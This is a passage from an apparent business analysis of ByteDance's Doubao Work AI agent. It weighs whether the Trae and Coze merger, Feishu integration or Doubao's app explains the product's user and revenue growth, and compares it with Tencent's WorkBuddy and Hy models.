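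Tencent similarly designs its Hy models together with its agent, WorkBuddy, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). When Hy4 came out, so many WorkBuddy users reached their limits on the first day that Tencent increased capacity tenfold. In Tencent's internal tests, the smaller Hy4 flash costs a twentieth as much per task as Hy4. WorkBuddy also offers DeepSeek and other outside models, so designing a model and an agent together can be useful even if users can choose a different model.

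The best test would be to run the same tasks in Doubao Work with Doubao 2.1 Pro and with the outside models, then compare the results and costs. The published figures from the 50-task test don't include ByteDance's own models, so they can't show whether close integration gave those models any advantage. According to the Yangtse Evening Post, users have been able since October to copy a conversation into a new one and continue it with another model, which lets them make a rough comparison themselves.

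The change also removed one possible drawback of the merger, that Trae Work's users would lose their choice of models if they moved to Doubao's products. People from Trae may have argued for keeping that choice, but competition from WorkBuddy explains the change at least as well.

### What could explain the growth

Users from Trae and Coze probably don't account for all of Doubao Work's 8 million daily users. In 2025, Trae had 1.6 million monthly users and Coze had 4.6 million, so even if all of them had switched and used Doubao Work every day, they would have made up only 6.2 million. Both products may have grown since then, but their users didn't have to switch, because ByteDance gave Trae Work's users a new Trae app and kept Coze open.

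Doubao is a much more likely source. Doubao Work was available inside Doubao's desktop version from the first day, and 4% of the app's daily users would be enough. Feishu's existing users were another obvious source, since they could open Doubao Work from inside Feishu.

Feishu is the best explanation for Doubao Work's revenue. It was growing quickly before ByteDance moved Trae and Coze, and more than nine in ten of its new customers were already buying AI products. CFi's *豆包工作ARR破20亿 飞书+火山引擎协同加速变现* (2026) credits Feishu's existing customers and Volcano Engine's sales force. If that is right, ByteDance's reorganization helped mainly through the July changes that brought Feishu together with Doubao and Volcano Engine, rather than through the August transfer of Trae and Coze, which was a separate decision.

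The market was also growing quickly, so a well-advertised product from the company behind Doubao would probably have gained many users under almost any organizational structure.

The August merger could have helped Doubao Work in less visible ways. Engineers from Trae and Coze may have sped up the updates after September, and ByteDance no longer had to promote Trae Work as a separate office app after October. Some Trae Work users presumably chose Doubao Work when their app closed. But the merger came too late to shape Doubao Work's first version, which already connected to Feishu, was part of Doubao's desktop program and had a free trial.

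Closing Coze's business plans had little time to affect the November figures, since ByteDance had announced the closure less than three weeks earlier. The effect should be easier to see in 2027, as customers on those plans choose a replacement. If many of them pay for Doubao Work and weren't already Feishu customers, that revenue will be much better evidence that the merger helped.
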